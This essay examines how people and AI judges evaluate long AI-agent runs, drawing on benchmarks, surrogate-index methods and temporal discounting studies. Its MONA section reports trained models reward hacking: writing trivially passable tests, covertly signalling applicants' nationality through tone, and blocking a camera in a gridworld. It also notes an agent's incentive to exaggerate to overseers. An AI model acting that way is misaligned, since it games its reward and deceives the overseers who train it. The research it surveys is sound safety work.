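An evaluator in 2026 may need most of an hour to judge one run by an AI agent, because the agent has searched the web, edited files, run commands and passed instructions to other agents. Comparing two short video clips takes seconds. A mistake early in a run may do no visible damage until much later. People usually agree on whether a run succeeded but often disagree about where a failed one went wrong.

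### What the evaluator has to read

*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,140 failed runs by agents on tasks such as fixing software, using websites and planning trips. The runs averaged 156 steps. A step might be a plan, a command, a search result or a message from one agent to another.

The records of one set of coding runs ranged from about 117,000 to 1.2 million characters. Two-thirds had more than 320,000 characters, or over 50,000 words at six characters a word. The 22 computer science students who labelled the runs typically spent 30 to 40 minutes on each, so they can't have read records of that size in full. They used an AI model's factual summaries to navigate the records and took their evidence from the originals.

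Reviews can take longer still. *AGENTHORIZON* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of desktop computer tasks with a median of 121 steps, each with a screenshot. The company that supplied the reviewers reported that the first review took 1.7 hours per recording and another took 1.2 hours. These reviewers were building a reference dataset, so ordinary raters might work faster.

If evaluators spent 35 minutes on each run, comparing 10,000 pairs of runs would take about 11,700 hours, which is roughly six years of full-time work for one person.

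### A nightly price recorded as a total

Delayed credit assignment is the problem of working out which earlier action deserves credit or blame for a later result. In one run that Zhang and colleagues describe, a user asked a team of agents to plan a three-day trip for one person from Plattsburgh to Fort Lauderdale on a $1,200 budget. The run lasted 223 steps.

| Step | What happened |
|---|---|
| 72 | A search returned prices for several places to stay, without stating whether they were per night |
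| 73 | The accommodation agent recorded the first price as a total for two nights |
| 74 | It did the same with the apartment it later chose, at $317 |
| 83 | It recommended that apartment |
| 86 | The planning agent assigned the money left over to food and activities |
| Later | A checking agent approved the budget |
| Near the end | The managing agent corrected the food and activities budget from $357 to $257, but left the accommodation at $317 |
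| 220 | The final itinerary listed the apartment for both nights, without a price |

The agent had mistaken a nightly price for a total. Two nights cost $634 and the flights cost $596, so the trip would cost $1,230 before food.

An evaluator who reads only the itinerary can't see this mistake, because the itinerary doesn't give the price of the apartment. If they also read the last few steps, they see the agent correcting the budget and may trust the agent more. To find the mistake, the evaluator has to notice the missing unit at step 72, know that the task quotes nightly prices, and follow the $317 through the rest of the run. The official result didn't reveal the mistake either, because the automatic scoring system failed the itinerary for breaking common-sense rules and never tested the budget.

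Zhang and colleagues blame step 73 because their rule picks the earliest step that introduced a decisive error no agent later repaired. This rule is sensible for finding the source of a problem, but a developer who wanted a better checking agent might care more about the step that approved the budget. If the evaluator only gives the whole run a bad rating, a reward model that divides the blame evenly among the steps will assign 1/223 of it to step 73 and the same amount to a good flight search.

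Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, examined 619 failures by six computer-using agents. Only 19% began with a slip such as clicking the wrong button. Most of the others began when an agent misread the screen, made a bad plan or stopped too early. These higher-level mistakes stayed hidden for a median of 17 steps, and 60% of them became visible only at the final step.

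The researchers also tested how much it helps to know where a mistake is. They restarted the agents from 2,250 points at or after a mistake. Without help, the agents completed the task 102 times. They succeeded 145 times when told that some earlier step was wrong, and 226 times when also told which step it was and the type of error. Most attempts still failed, but locating the mistake helped much more than reporting that there was one.

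### Agreement about success and about causes

In *LPS-BENCH*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked two people to label 216 runs as safe, unsafe or stopped by a technical failure, using written criteria for each task. The two agreed on 210 runs (97%). They had much less to decide because they already knew what to look for. In one task, for example, a user asks an agent to book theatre tickets for "the product leads" without naming them, and the criteria require the agent to notice the ambiguity before it tries to book.

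Annotators in the study by Hu and colleagues also worked from a list of requirements. Pairs of annotators agreed on whether the agent had completed its task in 89.2% to 98.6% of runs, depending on the agent. The highest figure is for an agent that completed only about 5% of its tasks. Two people who each passed a random 5% of its runs would agree about 90% of the time, because they would both fail nearly everything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

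κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 0 when people agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. It was 0.86 for this agent and between 0.77 and 0.88 for all three agents the researchers checked, which is still good agreement.

Agreement was much lower when annotators had to find the step where a failure began. Zhang and colleagues compared 310 pairs of labels from 294 runs:

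| Distance between the two chosen steps | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same step | 40.3% |
| 1 to 5 steps | 10.0% |
| 6 to 20 steps | 11.6% |
| More than 20 steps | 38.1% |

These annotators already knew that the run had failed. When they disagreed about the step, they mostly chose steps that were not close together, and in many cases they also blamed different agents. Two annotators chose the same step 59% of the time when they blamed the same agent, but only 4% of the time when they blamed different agents.

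Comparing 97% directly with 40% exaggerates the difference, because two people guessing at random among 150 steps would almost never agree. Because chance agreement is so low, the kappa for choosing a step is about 0.4, which is still far below the figures for judging success. The studies used different runs and annotators, so they can't show exactly how much harder it is to find a cause.

Success can also be harder to judge than these agreement figures suggest. Lù and colleagues started with 850 recordings of professional annotators carrying out a specific instruction. They excluded 327 (38%) as examples of success because reviewers had raised concerns that could not be resolved.

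### Why agreement is not accuracy

Disagreement puts a ceiling on accuracy. If every failed run has one correct starting point, two annotators who choose different steps can't both be right. When a share D of pairs disagree,

average accuracy ≤ 1 − D/2

In the data from Zhang and colleagues, D is 0.597, so at most about 70% of the paired labels can be correct. If annotators erred independently and never made the same mistake, 40.3% agreement would imply that about 63% of the labels were correct, since 0.63 squared is roughly 0.40. Two experts later settled the disagreements, which probably improved the published labels, but Zhang and colleagues warn that their agreement figures do not estimate the accuracy of those labels.

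High agreement among annotators doesn't guarantee accuracy, since they can all make the same error, such as misreading $317 as the price of two nights. They can also agree on a wrong judgment because they all follow the same bad written criterion.

Even perfect accuracy on these questions wouldn't show that evaluators can value effects that outlast the run. Suppose the purchasing agent spends an afternoon comparing suppliers, then signs the contract for action B. Evaluators might correctly decide that it followed its instructions and made no mistake at any step, but their labels wouldn't show whether they valued the later savings at $9,000 or $18,000.

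Of these studies, the one by Lù and colleagues comes closest to judging delayed effects, with a category called "bad side effect". It covers runs in which the agent completes the task but also does something unrequested, such as publishing material, that creates a cost, a risk or work for other people. Much of that harm comes after the run has ended, but the label records only that there was a side effect, not its size or how long it will last.

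### How AI judges compare

The best AI judge that Lù and colleagues tested, GPT-5.5, cost about $0.40 per run, far less than a human reviewer.

AI judges often agree with people about whether a run met written requirements. In the study by Chen and colleagues, the two annotators agreed on 210 runs, and DeepSeek-R1 gave the same label on 202 of them (96%). This figure excludes the six runs on which the annotators disagreed, which were probably among the hardest. Counting all six as errors would lower it to 93.5%. In *iOSWorld*, Jang, Woodside and colleagues (2026) found that an AI judge matched human labels on 89% of 128 phone-agent runs (κ = 0.77), though each run was limited to 50 steps. When the judge assessed each screenshot separately, it was more lenient but no better at telling good runs from bad ones.

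Similar overall pass rates can hide disagreements about particular runs. Hu and colleagues compared an AI judge with people on 245 of the runs they had restarted. The judge and the people each passed 29 runs, but only 22 runs were passed by both. A developer could use this judge to estimate accurately how often an agent succeeds, but training on its individual labels would reward seven runs that people had failed and penalise seven that they had passed.

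Agreement was weaker in *Beyond Final Answers* (Badave, Borse and colleagues, 2026), which covers 225 runs by agents doing industrial maintenance work. An AI judge and human reviewers looked for hallucinations, meaning claims or actions that the evidence, the task or the agent's role did not support. The AI judge found them in 79.1% of the runs and the people in 68.3%, with a kappa of only 0.456. Agreement may have been weaker because reviewers had to check each step against everything before it, which is closer to finding the source of an error than to checking a final result.

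Lù and colleagues made their test difficult by using runs that looked competent but carried out the wrong task. Annotators wrote pairs of similar instructions and recorded themselves following both. The researchers then swapped the instructions. A judge might see someone carefully design a logo with a pentagon when the instruction asked for a triangle. The table shows results for 528 of the harder cases.

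| Judge | Accepted successful runs | Rejected mismatched runs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, using tools to inspect the record | 71.8% | 90.0% | 80.9% |
| GPT-5.5, given the whole record at once | 56.4% | 80.7% | 68.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, using tools | 76.7% | 75.4% | 76.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B, given the whole record at once | 93.8% | 61.5% | 77.6% |

Claude and Qwen have similar averages but make different mistakes. If a developer used these judges to select training examples, Qwen would accept more than a third of the bad runs, while Claude would reject almost a quarter of the good ones. Tools helped GPT-5.5 but lowered Qwen's average to 70.4%.

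These scores probably understate what AI judges can do. The researchers chose the harder cases because three other models often got them wrong, and on the easier cases GPT-5.5 averaged 92.6% and Claude 94.6%. Stronger models have also come out since. But the test contained only near misses, so it doesn't show how well judges recognise an agent that crashes, keeps repeating the same steps or gradually strays from its task.

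In a separate test, a judge that saw only the instruction and the final screenshot scored 49.1%, no better than guessing. An evaluator who checks only how a run of this kind ended would face the same problem.

The AI judges had the most trouble naming bad side effects. Even GPT-5.5 rejected the run and gave the right category in only 24.1% of these cases, and Claude did so in 12.1%. GPT-5.5 usually detected a problem in these runs but often misclassified it. It accepted only about 30 of the 301 mismatched runs in the harder set, which included 107 with side effects, so it must have rejected at least about 77 of those. The wrong category may not matter to a developer who needs only a pass or fail, but one who wants to estimate later harm needs to know that there was a side effect.

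AI methods are worse still at finding where a failure began. Zhang and colleagues tested six methods on 1,140 runs, all using DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The methods found the exact step in between 2.8% and 24.1% of runs. The best method named the responsible agent in 51.1% of runs, compared with 40.3% for always naming the agent most often at fault in each set of tasks. Using other models raised the best result for the exact step to 31.5% on a smaller set of 200 runs.

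People are better at this, but not reliable. On the 294 runs that more than one person labelled, the best AI method matched a randomly chosen annotator about 23.5% of the time, while people matched one another in 40.3% of pairs. The method was also inconsistent. In three attempts on the same 30 runs, it chose the same step in any two attempts only 50% to 57% of the time.

### No direct test of streams

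Researchers could test this directly by asking evaluators to compare two AI actions that are worth the same in total, one with an immediate effect and the other with an effect spread over time. For example, they could tell evaluators to use a discount rate of 3% a year and offer them a choice between an action that saves $18,030 today and one that saves $100 a month for 20 years. The two have the same present value, so evaluators who consistently preferred one would be misvaluing at least one of them by that standard. Repeating the test with losses would show whether evaluators undervalue gradual harm, as the people who advised Mr Jones did.

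A limited search for an experiment of this kind found none, though one may exist.

The closest study of people is *Temporal Discounting in Software Engineering* (2019), in which developers stated how many days of work a long-term option would have to save before they would choose it over a short-term one. Moving the saving from one year away to two reduced its implied value by 70%, and moving it from four years to five reduced it by about 40%. The savings were uncertain, so some of this discounting may have been reasonable caution. Developers at two companies had almost identical discount curves, so evaluators with similar backgrounds might also share a discounting habit.

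That experiment varied how far ahead the developers had to look. To test how people value effects spread over time, researchers would have to keep the total value the same and vary only its timing.

Other studies ask AI models to choose between money now and money later. In *EconEvals* (2025), the options are $100 now or another amount one month to five years later, and models choose on a user's behalf. *Utility Engineering* (2025) offered GPT-4o, now an old model, $1,000 immediately or a different sum up to five years later. Its choices fitted a hyperbolic curve, meaning its discount rate fell as the delay grew. This could matter if developers used such a model as a judge, but neither study asked a model to evaluate another agent's work.

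*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) is a laboratory experiment on how people perceive AI models' choices. One of its questions is how many tokens in 60 days would be as good as 150 tokens in 30 days. Like the two studies of AI models, it uses a single delayed payment, so it doesn't test how people value a stream of payments.

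## Ways to improve or replace the evaluator's judgement

An evaluator who misjudges a stream of effects may have forecast the effects badly, weighted them inconsistently or added them up wrongly. Developers can help the evaluator with the step that failed, or give that step to someone or something else. The main options address different problems and need different information.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Problem it addresses |
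|---|---|---|---|
| Better displays | A forecast and a discount rate | Totals, rates and present values for the evaluator | Wrong arithmetic, sensitivity to format |
| Early measurements | Early results, and past records linking early results to late ones | A predicted long-term effect | Bad forecasts |
| Timing rules | When each run made progress | A preference between two runs | Hidden assumptions about time |
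| Approval of each step | An overseer's view of where the step will lead | A reward for that step alone | Schemes that earn reward over several steps |
| Valuation by an AI | A description of the effects | A price or a choice | Cost, fatigue, slips in arithmetic |

### Showing totals, rates and present values

The easiest change is to do the arithmetic for the evaluator. For action B, a display could show the $100 monthly saving, the $24,000 total and the present value of about $18,030 at 3% a year. It could also convert the $12,000 from action A into a monthly amount. At 3%, $12,000 today is worth as much as $67 a month for 20 years, so the evaluator would compare $67 a month with $100 a month.

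The conversion divides both present values by the same number, so it can't change which one is larger. If evaluators prefer B when they see present values and A when they see monthly amounts, they are reacting to the format. A developer could measure this by showing each version to a random half of the evaluators.

The evidence for such displays is indirect. People used the correct totals that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues showed them, but showing people a stock beside its flow led to compromise forecasts, which are not necessarily better. The message that Brown and colleagues tried barely narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices. It contained no price, so showing a computed present value might narrow the gap more, but nobody seems to have tried this with people who rate AI systems.

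A displayed present value is only as accurate as the forecast behind it. If the agent exaggerates the savings, evaluators may trust the precise figure on the screen more than their own rough guess. In Levi's experiment, finance-app users responded to an inflated index much as they did to an accurate one.

### Who sets the discount rate

The developer will choose the discount rate that the display uses unless they ask somebody else to. The choice hardly matters for short streams. A saving of $100 a month for one year is worth $1,181 at about 3% a year and $1,126 at about 12%. If the saving lasts 20 years, it is worth about half as much at the higher rate as at the lower one.

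The choice of discount rate is partly factual. A company that can borrow at 3% has a good reason to discount its own money at 3%. The chance that the savings will stop early is also factual, and it belongs in the forecast. An evaluator who both lowers the forecast and raises the discount rate because of this risk counts it twice.

No measurement can settle the remaining question of how much less an effect should count simply because it comes later. Suppose an AI tutor's style will do a student $100 worth of harm in 20 years. That harm counts as $100 today at a discount rate of zero, $55 at 3% and $9 at 12%. A developer who chooses 12% accepts this harm in return for any immediate benefit worth more than $9. The student and the school might disagree with that choice even if everyone's calculations are correct.

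Developers can reduce their own influence by showing the discount rate at which two options break even, which is about 8% for actions A and B. The company whose money is at stake then only has to decide whether its own rate is above or below 8%. This works less well when the effects switch between costs and savings more than once, such as a cost followed by savings and then a large clean-up bill, because there can be more than one break-even rate.

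### Predicting late effects from early ones

Doctors often use an early result, such as the size of a tumour, as a surrogate for a late one, such as survival. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, show how to combine several early results into one prediction. Their method needs two sets of records. One comes from an experiment that measured only early results. The other contains early and late results for people outside the experiment. Researchers use the outside records to learn how the late outcome Y depends on early results S and background characteristics X, and then apply this relationship to the people in the experiment:

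index = E[Y | S, X]

estimated effect = average index with the treatment − average index without it

Suppose a developer tries a new style of AI tutoring for a month. Homework marks rise by 6 points, and marks on an unaided test, taken without the AI, fall by 3. In older school records, each extra homework point predicts 0.1 more points on the final exam, and each extra point on the unaided test predicts 0.7 more. The predicted effect on the exam is 6 × 0.1 − 3 × 0.7 = −1.5 points. An evaluator who saw only the homework would have preferred the new style.

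The method requires the experiment to compare similar groups, which random assignment ensures. Its key assumption, surrogacy, is that once we know people's early results and background, knowing whether they received the treatment doesn't help us predict their late outcome. If the new tutoring style also makes students give up sooner on hard problems, in a way that neither mark measures, the exam results could fall by another 2 points without the index reflecting the drop. Researchers can't test this assumption with the two sets of records alone, because neither contains both the treatment and the late outcome.

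Early results must also predict late ones in the same way in both sets of records. Predictions based on records from before students had AI help may overestimate how well students with good homework marks will do later.

Athey and colleagues checked their method on a Californian job-training programme from the 1980s. In Riverside, researchers had nine years of results for 4,405 welfare recipients in the programme and 1,040 in a comparison group. Athey and colleagues set the late results aside and tried to predict them from the early ones, using records of 13,725 people in three other places to learn how the two were related.

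| Estimate of the programme's average effect | Employment rate | Earnings per quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Measured over nine years | +6.4 points | +$249 |
| Average of the first six quarters | +11.7 points | +$327 |
| Surrogate index, using six quarters | +6.1 points | +$239 |
| Surrogate index, using one quarter | +1.1 points | +$42 |

The programme raised employment most in its early years, so projecting the early gain forward would have given an estimate nearly twice the true effect. An evaluator who multiplied an unusually good first month by 240 would make the same kind of error. The index avoided this error, but only with more than a year of data.

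The surrogate estimate's accuracy may have been partly luck. In Athey and colleagues' own tests, the relationship between early and late results differed between Riverside and the other places. Without the surrogacy assumption, the six quarters of data were consistent with anything from an 18.6-point fall in employment to a 12.4-point rise.

Surrogacy can also fail when something else affects both early and late results. People with a lot of free time tend to use an online service more this week and to still be using it next year. If a change increases this week's use, an index based on such records will overestimate how much it improves retention. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes the worst case, known as the surrogate paradox, in which a change increases short-term engagement but reduces long-term retention.

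Such reversals seem to be uncommon in practice. *Evaluating for the long term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities, most of whom did not consider reversals a widespread problem. The paper cites a Netflix analysis of 200 experiments, in which the decision at two weeks would have matched the decision at two months 95% of the time. The experts also found it hard to improve on the simplest predictor of a long-term effect, the early effect on the same measure.

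That predictor's estimate of the job-training programme's effect on employment was almost twice the true size, but it had the right sign. The sign may be enough to decide whether to launch a new feature, but choosing between actions A and B requires the size. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) also shows how the simple predictor can fall short. It used early data to decide which customers should receive a treatment. Choosing them to maximise revenue in the first one to six months did not detectably improve on the existing policy. After the first month, however, estimates from a surrogate index were indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue over 18 months.

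Short-term effects are more likely to reverse when a change affects quality. Sigerson and colleagues describe a Facebook experiment that ranked some users' feeds without certain quality signals, including a penalty for clickbait. These users were more active after a month but less active after two years. People might likewise use a flattering chatbot more at first and less later, in which case a month-long test would be misleading.

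### Training on early signs of long-term value

Using a proxy as a reward is riskier than using it to measure an effect, because training pushes the system towards whatever raises the proxy. Pinterest, a service for finding and saving images, has used a proxy as a reward at scale. Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, first looked for early behaviour that predicts whether people keep coming back.

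The researchers studied people who had used Pinterest on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks. About 4% of them then became regular users, active on at least three days in each of the next two weeks. Saving images and following one image to related ones both predicted this change. After the researchers accounted for how many images people had been shown, clicking on many images predicted a lower chance of becoming a regular user, though without that adjustment it had predicted a higher one. The model was modestly accurate. Given one person who became a regular user and one who did not, it ranked them correctly 65% to 70% of the time.

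The researchers then added three kinds of reward to the system that ranks images. One rewards saves, downloads and screenshots later in the same session. Another rewards engagement with a subject that is new to the user. The third is a penalty for images that people open and leave almost at once. In the versions that predict these rewards separately, the ranking score for an image x is

s(x) = Σ w_i × p_i(x)

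where p_i(x) is the predicted value of each immediate or later result and w_i is its weight. The team chooses weights that keep immediate engagement steady while improving retention. These weights do much the same job as a discount rate, so the value judgement has moved from the evaluator to the team that sets them.

In experiments lasting three to four weeks, rewarding later downloads and screenshots increased the number of sessions with meaningful activity by 0.36% and the number of weekly users by 0.1%. A penalty initially applied to any image that a user left within one second without doing anything useful afterwards. Overall home page results improved, but longer measurement showed engagement and retention declining among less frequent users. Wang and colleagues shortened the limit to half a second for these users, and the trend became positive.

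The first version of the penalty shows why developers have to keep checking a proxy against the outcome it stands for. Even a perfect proxy for retention would not show whether users benefit, because people may return often to a service that does them no good. A month is also too short to reveal effects that take years to appear.

Early measurements can also help divide credit between actions. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (Liu, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that decides 12 times a week whether to suggest exercise, but can measure how people feel about exercise only once a week. One version divides the weekly score between the 12 decisions using earlier results, such as the number of steps people take in the four hours after each one. The system also estimates whether people still find it useful, because too many suggestions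 could annoy them and do harm a week or more later. The researchers compare versions in a simulator built from earlier trial data, so the comparison can't show how well the approach works with real users.

### Stating preferences about timing

An evaluator can prefer earlier progress without choosing a discount rate. *Offline Preference-Based Trajectory Evaluation* (Diaz, 2026) assumes only that the same amount of progress is better when it comes sooner, and offers three ways to compare runs on that basis.

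Suppose two agents complete the same task, which has four equally important parts.

| Share of task completed | Run X | Run Y | Who gets there first | Who was faster since the previous level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | step 2 | step 9 | X | X |
| 50% | step 6 | step 12 | X | Y |
| 75% | step 10 | step 15 | X | Y |
| 100% | step 20 | step 18 | Y | Y |

The runs would tie on a test that records only success. Lexicographic return compares the runs by the highest level of progress that they reached at different times. Here that level is full completion, so Y wins.

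Return-paired preference compares the runs at every level. If g(R) is the step at which a run first reaches level R, the score for X is

Σ (R_k − R_{k−1}) × sign[g_Y(R_k) − g_X(R_k)]

Each level counts for a quarter. X is ahead at three levels and behind at one, so it scores 0.75 − 0.25 = +0.5 and wins. Interval-paired preference instead compares how long each run took to get from one level to the next. Y was faster on three of the four stretches, so X scores −0.5 and Y wins.

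Which of these answers is correct depends on what the person values. Lexicographic return suits someone who needs only the finished product, return-paired preference suits someone who can use each part as it arrives, and interval-paired preference suits someone who cares more about steady progress than a quick start. If developers state which rule they chose, others can at least see this value judgement.

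Diaz tested the rules on five groups of benchmarks. Comparing agents only by success produced ties on about 75% of tasks, and the new rules reduced this to about 35%. Diaz also shows that success rate and average speed can mislead an evaluator who sees only those two measures. In one example, an agent completes all five tasks in 7.2 steps on average, while another completes four in 7.75 steps. The first looks better on both measures, but the second was faster on four of the five tasks.

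The tests show that the rules distinguish between agents more often, but not that the rules match what people want. The rules also can't weigh the length of a delay against the size of the gain. Suppose we count the $24,000 that action B eventually saves as full completion. Action A reaches every level up to $12,000 first, and only B reaches the levels above that, so return-paired preference gives a tie. It would still give a tie if B saved $100 a day instead of $100 a month, because it counts only which action reaches each level first, not how much sooner. Lexicographic return would choose B however long the savings took. Since Diaz assumes that progress never falls, the rules can't handle a gradual loss unless someone first redefines what counts as progress.

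### Approving each step in advance

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an agent credit for a step if high rewards follow later. The agent may therefore learn a series of steps that earns a high score in a way its designers would not want, which researchers call reward hacking. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose to remove the incentive for such plans. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The agent considers only the reward for its next step, but that reward includes an overseer's opinion of how useful the step will be in the long run:

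ordinary training maximises r_t + γr_{t+1} + γ²r_{t+2} + …

MONA maximises r_t + approval_t

Suppose the purchasing agent can set up honest accounts or accounts that count some savings twice. The honest accounts get an approval of 2 from the overseer and later lead to rewards of 5, while the inflated ones get an approval of 1 and later lead to rewards of 9. Under ordinary training without discounting, the inflated accounts score 10 and the honest ones 7, so the agent learns to inflate. Under MONA, the honest accounts score 2 and the inflated ones 1. If the overseer misses the double counting and gives both an approval of 2, an agent trained with MONA still gains nothing by inflating the accounts. The method's main attraction is that it can prevent a harmful plan the overseer has not noticed.

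Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three artificial settings. In one, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but so simple that a bad program could pass them. With MONA, it earned a lower reward, but its programs did better on separate, more demanding tests. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement, so the size of the effect may differ in normal use.

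In another setting, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then made a decision using only the rewritten version. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality through its tone. In one case, it described the same finances more harshly when the applicant was English than when she was Welsh. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the ordinary agent's performance fell sharply, but the MONA agent's hardly changed.

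The third setting was a simple grid in which an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole but could get more reward by blocking a camera and pushing in two. The agent trained with MONA did not learn this trick, but agents that planned further ahead did. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the MONA agent performed the intended task less reliably. Even with large errors, the researchers could still find a planning horizon that gave good results without the trick.

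That last result is less reassuring for streams of effects, because it involved random errors rather than shared errors like those in the pension experiments. If an overseer values action B at $9,000 instead of $18,030, an agent trained with MONA will learn to choose A. The actual savings won't correct this, because the overseer's approval must not depend on what happened after the agent acted.

Farquhar and colleagues' loan experiment shows why they insist on this. When they replaced the overseer's opinion with the result of letting a fixed model make the decision, the agent again learned to hint at nationality, because the hints improved the result. Early measurements of what the agent's own actions achieved could create the same problem, so a developer can't safely add a reward like Pinterest's to MONA. An overseer can still use a discount rate, a calculator or lessons from past projects.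 Farquhar and colleagues also suggest paying for research or a prediction market when a decision justifies the cost.

Hindsight simulation corrects bad forecasts but can reward an agent for influencing the outcome that evaluators see. MONA doesn't reward that influence, but it leaves bad forecasts uncorrected. Hindsight simulation seems better suited to a chatbot giving advice about a purchase, and MONA to an agent that can interfere with its own measurements over many steps.

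MONA also leaves the agent with an incentive to exaggerate to the overseer, because a false report can win approval in a single step. The method may also rule out good plans that people don't understand. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo made a move that experts first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it in advance. In early 2025 Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time, because they thought the risks were still small enough for developers to rely on monitoring.

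### Asking an AI to value the stream

Current AI models can easily write and run a program that adds up 240 discounted payments, so a model can do the arithmetic for the evaluator if a developer supplies the payments and the rate. Using an AI judge is harder when nobody tells it how to treat time, because its verdict then depends on whatever preferences the model has.

*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports results from a standard questionnaire with 27 choices between a smaller payment now and a larger one later. The answers give a discount parameter k, where a payment of $A after D days is worth A / (1 + kD) today.

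| Who answered | k | Consistency of answers | Implied value today of $100 in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (comparison group from an earlier study) | 0.013 | 96% | $17 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | 89% | $52 |
| Qwen3-8B, Gemini and Claude | 0.0016 | 93% | $63 |

The models were much more patient than people, but still less patient than a company that can borrow at 3%, for which $100 in a year is worth $97 today. If the formula also held for long streams, action B would be worth about $5,200 to the most patient models and $1,100 to the people, so both would choose A. Applying answers about single payments to a 20-year stream is a big extrapolation, so the true figures could be very different.

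How much a model discounts delayed effects also depends on its instructions. Asking the two Qwen models to answer as heroin users raised their discount rate, k, by a factor of about 1.6. A developer could use instructions to set the rate deliberately, but an unrelated instruction about an AI judge's character might also change it.

Some models may not have a stable discount rate. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) gave models choices with many combinations of amounts and delays. A consistent chooser should wait more often when the extra payment is larger and less often when the delay is longer. Most models, including several that reason at length before answering, did not follow this pattern. A questionnaire can still produce a value of k for such a model, but that value may not predict its other choices.

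Models can also react to wording, as the people who priced pensions did. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on choices between safe and risky options, described as either gains or losses. Without extra information, all six chose the safe option less often when the options were described as losses, by 27 to 79 percentage points. Access to four cards of information reduced the gap to ten points or less for four of the models, but it was still 32 points for Llama 4 Maverick and grew from 60 to 66 points for GPT-4o-mini. These choices were about risk, not time, and newer models have since replaced most of the six. But the result suggests that giving an AI judge more information will not always stop wording from affecting its verdicts.

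There is less evidence on whether models confuse stocks with flows. *BEAMS* (2026) tested AI tools that help people build models of stocks and flows. The tools generally passed basic tests of describing how one quantity affects another but were weaker at quantitative modelling. In *KiranaBench* (2026), language models ran a simulated neighbourhood shop for a month. Some kept ordering perishable goods they could not sell in time, so the value of their stock rose while their cash ran down, and in several runs the shop ended up unable to pay its bills. A simple scripted shopkeeper kept both stock value and cash roughly level. The models may have lost track of what was accumulating, or understood it and still ordered badly.

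A brief search found no study that asked a language model to buy and sell the same annuity, or to find when the department store was fullest. Developers could run both tests with little work, because the questions and human results already exist. They would need to change the numbers and the setting, because models may have seen the published versions during training.
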